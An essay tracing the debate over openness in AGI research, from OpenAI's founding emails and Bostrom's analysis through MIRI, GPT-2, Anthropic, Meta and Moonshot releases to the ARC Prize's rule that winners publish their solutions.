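# Should AGI research and prize-winning solutions be open source? The ARC Prize rule and the case for keeping frontier work closed

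## The first arguments for and against openness, 2015 to 2021

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and the people trying to build it disagree about whether to publish what they learn. ARC Prize, a competition that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, pays only teams that publish their solutions. OpenAI, Anthropic and some safety researchers withhold part of their work for safety, commercial advantage or both. The main arguments on each side appeared between 2015, when OpenAI was founded, and 2021.

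Some of the disagreement comes from the word "open", which covers several things. In open research, a developer publishes its algorithms and findings in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Open-source code comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A developer can also release a trained model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, or share its training data or safety methods. A rival who downloads the weights can run the model the same day, while one who has only the paper must still pay to train it. Data can matter as much as the weights or the paper. When OpenAI launched, Neil Lawrence argued in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* that open algorithms were only a first step.

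In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. He includes capabilities, plans and goals among them, since a company can tell the public what its systems do without explaining how.

### OpenAI's founding promise

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Their emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contain reservations about openness from the start. In June Altman expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". On 20 November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology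 that might endanger humanity.

Three weeks later, on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) gave the public a simpler message. It introduced itself as a non-profit that would share any patents with the world and whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". Fortune (2015), reporting the same day, contrasted the plan with research ultimately guided by commercial interests. The announcement only encouraged publication, but Altman promised in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Musk's reasoning was that many AIs, each an extension of some individual's will, were probably safer than a few.

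Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves time. The hope is that the best researchers will see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving Dr. Good an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery online, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing. Alexander describes openness as "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed" of research.

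Alexander states two conditions that his argument depends on. AI must go from well below human ability to well above it very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and powerful AI must be hard to control. If progress is slow and AI is easy to control, he grants that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense, because the remaining worry is who owns the machines. He thinks that worry is smaller because governments have restrained monopolies before, and because a world in which the rich have better software is much less bad than extinction.

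Bill Hibbard (2016) replied in favour of open source in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and pointed to the amount of computing the first human-level AI would require. If only a few organisations own enough hardware, publication would enable fewer people to build such an AI than Alexander feared, but it would still help the organisations with the most computing power.

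On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released emails, sent Alexander's essay to Musk and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, who answered within the hour. Sutskever restated the essay's case fairly and did not rebut it. If takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

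OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued the company, as evidence that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It is good evidence of that, but the text of OpenAI's post ends the quotation just before the clause about recruitment, which UPI (2024) printed in its news report. The clause suggests that the founding promise of openness was partly a way to recruit researchers. Three days before the launch, Musk had written to Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Bostrom observes more generally that researchers want to publish because publication builds their reputations, so a laboratory competing for them has a self-interested reason to be open. A laboratory with only that reason would lose it once it could attract researchers in some other way.

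OpenAI made some of its reservations public. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired* who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman wrote that it was in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI promised on an early version of its mission page not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns.

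The reservation became policy in the OpenAI Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on 10 April 2018. OpenAI still counted publishing most of its research among the public goods it provided, but it now expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The mission statements in OpenAI's US tax filings changed similarly. Simon Willison (2026) compared these annual statements in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In the filing for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted "to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Fortune (2026) also found those words in the filing for 2017, but the 2018 filing omitted them.

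The Charter gives safety as the reason for publishing less, but OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. By its own later account, OpenAI realised in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars a year in computing, and by the end of that year its founders were discussing a for-profit company. A company that must earn a return on its research has a reason to keep it private. The documents from 2018 do not show how much each motive counted.

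### Bostrom's analysis

Alexander and Sutskever both argued from a single scenario. Bostrom tried to separate the effects of openness by time period and by kind of openness, and his conclusion was more mixed.

He begins with the near term. Software and knowledge are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, so opening existing research spreads it at almost no cost. The gain is small because much AI research was already public when he wrote.

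Over a period long enough for new research to reach the market, openness may reduce firms' spending on research, because a firm that cannot keep an idea to itself may not recover the cost of finding it. Bostrom lists several offsetting factors. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start even without secrecy. Firms also do research to stay able to understand other people's work, and openness avoids duplicated effort and patent disputes. He cannot tell what the net effect would be if a law or professional norm imposed openness on everyone. The case for openness is stronger when a single developer or funder chooses it, since this leaves other firms' incentives mostly unchanged. Bostrom cites one economic model in which even philanthropic openness slows growth by crowding out private research, but on balance he finds it plausible that a philanthropic funder speeds progress more by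 funding open science, at least for theoretical work. A prize that requires publication is similar to this kind of funding.

Bostrom counts faster progress as a benefit in the near term. For the long term, he asks about the control problem, which is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever commands such AI uses it for the common good.

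The most important consideration for the control problem is that openness tightens the race between developers. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. A leader in a tight race cannot pause, or accept a safety measure that slows its system, without losing the lead. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

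Openness also helps with control because it lets outsiders examine the work. Bostrom suspects that this scrutiny benefits safety more than capability. Developers who deceive themselves about what their system can do soon find out when it fails at the task, but a mistaken belief that it is safe may last much longer.

Politically, openness lowers the chance that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI, which was Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts this but doubts Musk's further claim that many AIs would keep one another in check, because their systems may share the same flaw if developers all start from the same published code. He also worries that if many independent groups held powerful AI, it would be harder to coordinate against a technology that favours attack over defence.

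Openness also changes which groups have a chance of success. Bostrom illustrates this with a small model, which he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A lone researcher working for *y* years finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all.

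For example, if ten researchers compete against one for a single year, with *r* = 0.1 and three ideas to find, then *p* is about 0.095 and *q* about 0.63. If both sides work in secret, the group is roughly 290 times as likely to succeed. If the first two ideas are already public, the advantage falls to under seven times. Publication therefore makes small teams more competitive, which supporters of open competitions will welcome. But Bostrom notes that where hardware is plentiful and one last insight is missing, openness makes it more likely that a small group will find that insight and take control of the future.

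His recommendations depend on what is shared. Openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else, because rivals that adopt them become less dangerous. Sharing a better learning algorithm, by contrast, helps rivals catch up. Openness about what systems can do helps governments and the public prepare, though it may also spur rivals on. Openness about goals is generally welcome, since competitors who expect to share in the winner's success have less reason to cut corners.

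Bostrom also considers the plan in Sutskever's email, to start open and close later. The plan may work, since early results would have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. But a developer that can stop being open when AGI is near has not credibly committed to sharing it, and the hope of preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons to be open.

### What a twelve-month lead is worth

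The argument about racing is that openness can shrink the leading developer's lead and leave it less time for safety. Bostrom supposes that the work needed to control an AI takes six months after the rest of the AI is finished. If the leading developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, it can pause for six months to do this work and resume with a six-month lead. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to three months, the rival catches up when the control work is only half done.

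A developer can pause without losing its lead only if the necessary work takes less time than the lead lasts. If publication cuts the lead from 12 months to three, it changes the outcome only when the work takes between three and 12 months. Two months of work could be finished within either lead, while two years would be too long for both. Openness may also shorten the work. If outside researchers using published methods cut it from six months to two, a three-month lead would be enough. Nobody in this debate had measured the length of the lead or of the work.

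The argument also assumes that a developer with a 12-month lead would spend it on safety. Bostrom shows that a lead makes a pause possible, but he gives no example of a developer that used one for safety. The leader would have to know that it was ahead, which is harder if its rivals are secretive too. It would also have to resist using the time to extend its lead or sell products. OpenAI's early emails are not encouraging on this point. In February 2016 Musk told colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and three days later that they would hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", Google's AI laboratory. A leader that thinks this way will not believe that it is 12 months ahead.

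In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The Charter has no matching rule for how OpenAI would use a lead of its own.

None of this refutes the racing argument, since developers can pause only if a pause is possible. But the benefit of secrecy has to be discounted for the chance that the secretive developer behaves badly, and Bostrom observes that most groups will regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are. People worried about safety disagreed about how large the discount should be. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI's sharing helps new and possibly less careful rivals enter the race. But Krakovna (2016),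 in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement both within and outside the AI safety community, and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

### MIRI closes its research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that worked on the theory of aligning AI with human interests, went further than OpenAI. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. This policy doesn't fit Bostrom's distinction, since MIRI was withholding safety research.

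Soares's reason was that nobody can reliably tell the two kinds of research apart in advance. He argued that insights about alignment might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the error, which makes computation more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. They might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise pictures of cats by itself but was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. It can take years to find out which kind of insight one has.

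The other reasons concerned the researchers. MIRI staff reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. Writing up half-formed ideas took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders got much from them. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had put Faraday's ideas into equations.

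Soares also listed drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new staff, would get less criticism and fewer ideas from outside researchers, and would give donors less information to judge it by. He still predicted "a significant net speed-up to our research progress", and wrote that none of his colleagues expected the research to die out soon.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about, an attempt to find foundations for AI that did not depend on current machine learning, had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus, partly because they felt progress was too slow. Soares could not say whether the problem was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI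 repeated this assessment in a later strategy update and prioritized policy and public communication over research.

Ambitious theoretical research usually fails, and this project might have failed in public too, so secrecy was not necessarily the cause. But secrecy clearly limited what others could learn from the failure. Soares was left with three possible explanations, and outside researchers, who might have found the faulty step or avoided repeating it, had almost nothing to examine. The results also did not show the predicted speed-up.

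### GPT-2 and publication norms

OpenAI acted on the Charter's reservation in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It withheld the weights of the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Over the following months it released successively larger versions, which it called staged release. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

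Critics objected that academics could not check or study GPT-2 without access to the full model, and that OpenAI's announcement fed exaggerated fears. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, researchers from Brown University, released a replication of the full-sized model, arguing that withholding the weights achieved little because so many people could do the same. Because OpenAI had published the ideas behind the model and it was cheap to train, withholding the weights delayed the release of a comparable model by about six months.

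In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) later called the nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. He is surely right about GPT-2. Opponents of secrecy can fairly cite the episode as a false alarm, but GPT-2 was a weak model, so the episode doesn't show what releasing a much stronger one would do.

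The episode turned a question about AGI into a practical one about publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers publish, delay or withhold. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Much of the AI debate had drawn on computer security, where publishing a software flaw often favours defence because the maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers cannot assume the same, because some misuses have no patch. For example, nobody can send the public an update that stops them believing convincing fake text. The balance depends on whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would have discovered the technique anyway. If they would have, withholding it mainly deprives defenders.

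The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, turned the discussion into advice in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It advised researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, research leaders to review those risks early in a project, and conferences to consider them in peer review. The recommendations covered how to weigh publication but left the decision to withhold work to whoever had done the research.

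## The leading companies choose what to withhold, 2020 to 2026

After GPT-2, a few companies with products to sell came to make the most important decisions about publication. OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its best models and later stopped describing how it made them. Anthropic adopted a policy of not publishing its capabilities research (work that improves what AI systems can do). Meta gave away its best models until 2025 but now withholds the strongest ones.

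### OpenAI closes its models

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API). Customers' programs send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back, so the weights never leave the company. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the model. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the API, whereas nobody can adjust access to an open model that "turns out to have harmful applications".

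To limit misuse, OpenAI started with a private beta, reviewed every application before launch, and cut off customers for harassment, spam or deception. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is such an application.

The point about cost is less convincing. If only large companies could run GPT-3, most spammers could not, so the expense made a release less dangerous as well as less useful. OpenAI could also have published the weights and sold access, though other companies might then have undercut its prices.

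OpenAI still published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size, design and training data mixture. Meta used this information to train a model of the same size, OPT-175B, and offered the weights to researchers in May 2022. This was two years after the paper, compared with six months for the replication of GPT-2.

With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the methods too. Its technical report of March 2023 contains test scores and a discussion of risks, but nothing about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge "Flat out, we were wrong" about the company's earlier openness. If AGI is going to be extremely powerful, he said, it makes no sense to open-source it. Fortune (2023) reported the remark alongside suggestions that the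 company rename itself "ClosedAI". Sutskever had already told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science once AI was built, so he had changed his mind less than the remark implies.

*OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be* includes a complaint from Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI that OpenAI had written 98 pages without disclosing anything about the contents of the training set. Without that information, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has solved a test question or seen the answer in training. Lifeboat's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* reports that other critics said secrecy also made it harder to develop safeguards against systems like GPT-4. OpenAI said in the technical report that it planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure.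 Confidential advisers might catch a safety problem, but other scientists still could not reproduce the work.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason counted, because a company would hide its training methods whether it feared rivals or misuse. In the same interview, Sutskever said that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

A company's behaviour reveals more about its motives when safety and competition favour different choices. A company that cared only about safety would keep a dangerous model closed even if a rival's free model was taking its customers, while one that cared only about competition would open a model whenever that helped the business. OpenAI faced a similar situation in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Sam Altman admitted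 that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and, Fortune (2025) reported, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

The timing suggests a commercial motive. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune that value was moving from models to the applications that businesses build on them, and that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who did not want ChatGPT or the API. But competition does not explain so well why OpenAI, before the release, trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It found that the copy was still less capable than o3, a closed model it already sold. The test suggests concern about safety, though fear of a scandal could also explain it. OpenAI kept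 its strongest models closed throughout, which fits both commercial and safety motives.

### Anthropic keeps its methods private

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic separates capabilities research from work on making models helpful and honest, and from tests of whether that work succeeds. It says it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Unlike OpenAI in the GPT-4 report, Anthropic does not mention competition, although the policy also keeps its methods from rivals. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found the essay unpersuasive because Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to go faster, and the company did not explain why they would resist them.

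There was some evidence that a leading developer would use its lead for safety work. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude about a year later, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Bostrom gave no example of a developer using a lead this way, and Anthropic's delay comes close to one. Waiting also put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime and won the first mass market for chatbots. The launch also limited what the delay could achieve, since Anthropic could put off a race only until another company started one.

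The policy also depends on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research, which MIRI had thought nobody could do reliably. Anthropic acknowledges a dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also makes chatbots much more useful and therefore easier to sell. Anthropic replies that later safety techniques would have been impossible without it. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic adds that a safety method that makes models more valuable may encourage other developers to invest in safety.

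In 2023 a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted its capabilities to be near the front, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter thought Claude already seemed better than anything else the public could use. Anthropic's account of holding back the first Claude contains no promise about later models, and in March 2024 the company presented Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most standard tests. By October 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of the best models from Meta, OpenAI and Google on traditional benchmarks.

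Withholding papers does not prevent this kind of acceleration, because a rival that sees a better product learns that it is possible and has a reason to spend more on matching it.

In the 2023 essay Anthropic also said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It adopted such a policy that September, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company was abandoning a "veneer of safety". In her view, Anthropic's policies had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harms that chatbots already cause.

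The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised a broader protest on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also says that Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges and "is not a safe AI company". In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

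The signatories disagree about openness. They include Nate Soares, who closed MIRI's research, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Their complaint is about racing and broken trust, so it does not show that Anthropic should publish more. But trust matters more when a company is closed, because outsiders who cannot inspect its methods have to rely on its promises, and Anthropic has shown that it can change them on its own.

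Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the strategy 12 days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques and adopts responsible practices that other companies then copy. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also admits in a footnote that safety practices can spread from a company that is not leading, which weakens the case for being first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces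 its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

Amodei's strongest new evidence is that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some launches and gave outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The evaluators could help with the problem of trust if they are free to report what they find.

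Amodei also gives figures that the early debate lacked, writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up half of a typical lead over the nearest American rival. A company with a three-month lead could not stop for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example without falling behind.

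The six-week delay is short by Amodei's own standard, however. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

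Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei agrees that one company cannot do enough alone and wants legislation, but he rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

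### Meta's case for openness

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was the best-known opponent of closed research. He argued that the field moves faster when everyone can build on everyone else's work. When DeepSeek released R1, he pointed out that the company had benefited from open research and software, such as Meta's PyTorch and Llama, and that others could now build on DeepSeek's ideas. This is good evidence that openness speeds up research, but openness also helped a rival catch up with the leaders, which is what people who worry about an AI race fear.

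In October 2023 LeCun also signed a statement, organised by the software non-profit Mozilla, that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Model weights are harder to inspect than ordinary software. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading published code, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading billions of weights. Outsiders can still test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, and can retrain it to see what a malicious user could make it do. If they discover a flaw, though, the developer cannot replace the copies that people have already downloaded.

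LeCun also did not want a handful of companies to control all the AI systems through which he expected people to get more of their information. He could accept the risks of openness more easily than Alexander because he thought language models were a long way from human-level intelligence and AI would improve gradually. Alexander had conceded that openness made sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control, so they disagreed mainly about how AI would develop.

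Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, added a business case for releasing models openly in a letter published with the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. He argued that developers could adapt an open model to their needs, keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. Meta already depended on Apple's rules for phones, and he wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed AI system in the same way. Because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, he wrote, releasing them would not undercut its revenue.

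Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep deliberate misuse by criminals in check. This assumes that the side with more computing power wins, but Bostrom had worried about technologies that favour the attacker. Zuckerberg also doubted that closed companies could keep their models from foreign spies, since a stolen model fits on a thumb drive. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay training while it improved the security of its weights suggests that his doubt was reasonable.

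Zuckerberg's position changed within a year or so. In July 2025, after Meta had reorganised its AI work to pursue superintelligence, he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company that would build AI that learns how the physical world works. He had long favoured that approach over language models, so his departure is only weak evidence that he disagreed with Meta about openness.

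Meta at first kept its next family of models, Muse, closed. It changed course in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model described in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). That is more than four times the size of GPT-3, yet Meta says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. OpenAI's argument that only larger companies could use the weights of such models no longer holds.

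Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, calls this a partial reversal. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and Meta had already released version 1.3. Meta's best models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it announced a few days earlier, are closed.

Muse Spark Open isn't open source in the usual sense either. Lambert explains that a company needs a separate licence from Meta if it puts the model in its products and earns more than $20 million a month. Meta's terms also limit how people use the model, and they extend to its outputs. Lambert notes that other developers of open models use revenue thresholds to get a share of the income when companies resell access. Meta now has its own API, which weakens Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that the company had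 little to lose from openness.

Meta gave the open version extra safety training and said the model met the company's thresholds for release. Meta also recommends that developers add their own safeguards, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave them out. The better argument for the release is that it added little to what attackers already had. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models that Chinese companies had released months earlier. By this point Meta, like OpenAI, had released the weights of a weaker model while keeping its best ones closed.

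### Moonshot filters a model before releasing it

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried to make its release less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. It introduced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 as an improved version of Kimi K3, and published the weights by 4 November, as promised. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the company's precautions with growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

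The filtering therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, probably because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The filtered model evidently still competes with the best closed ones, but it is also much better at hacking than the model Moonshot released in July.

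Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. Outsiders can now test how much of the lost ability this would restore. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks, but noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights.

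## ARC Prize makes publication a condition of winning, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot each decided for themselves what to release. In June 2024, François Chollet and Mike Knoop tried to influence such decisions by offering more than $1 million in prizes for solving a set of puzzles, on condition that the winners made their methods public. Chollet was then an AI researcher at Google, and Knoop had co-founded Zapier, a company that automates work across different software.

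### The puzzles and the rule

Chollet had published the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each one typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in a pair is the first after some change, for example with every enclosed hole filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the change from the pairs and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours.

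Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that each puzzle is meant to follow a different logic, so memorising old ones should not help with new ones. A solver needs only ideas children acquire by about age four, such as counting and recognising objects. Two people who tried the 100 hidden puzzles that decided the prizes scored 97% and 98%. GPT-4o, prompted directly, scored 5% on a separate hidden set the organisers keep for commercial models.

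Contestants uploaded their programs to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Kaggle ran each program for up to 12 hours on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. Without a connection, contestants could not use closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so anyone who wanted to use a language model needed one with downloadable weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, Knoop explained that working offline also kept the hidden puzzles from leaking, and that the limit on computing stopped contestants from simply trying every possible program.

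A team had to put its solution in the public domain to win money. For the second year, ARC Prize (2025) required entrants to release all the code and methods they wrote themselves under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse the work without crediting its author. Code by other people needed only a licence that allows public sharing, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3. ARC Prize kept these terms for 2026.

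The looser terms for other people's work are necessary because contestants usually build on existing work. In 2024 the ARChitects team adapted an eight-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, and the MindsAI team adapted a model from Salesforce. The open competition therefore depended on large companies releasing their models' weights.

Earlier ARC-AGI competitions had no publication rule. In Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2024, Knoop says the organisers therefore knew little about past contestants' methods. The best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to 33% in 2023. Yet in 2020, 49% of the hidden puzzles were solved by at least one team. Chollet and colleagues treat that figure as a flaw in the test, because the teams all used brute-force search. It is also evidence for sharing, since the programs together solved more than twice as many puzzles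 as the best one alone, although a combined program would still have had to pick the right answer in two attempts.

### The founders' argument

Chollet and Knoop explained why they wanted open solutions on the day of the launch, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI needs new ideas more than it needs larger models.
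2. New ideas come from many people building on one another's published work, as happened with the transformer, the design behind modern language models.
3. The frontier labs have stopped publishing their best work.
4. Therefore progress towards AGI is slower than it would otherwise be.

Chollet supports the first premise by arguing that enlarging a language model gives it more memorised skills without making it better at handling novelty. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and early 2024, but scores on ARC-AGI hardly moved. A result from the first weeks of the competition also supports his argument. Ryan Greenblatt, competing on a secondary leaderboard that allowed internet access, raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping the ones that worked on the example pairs.

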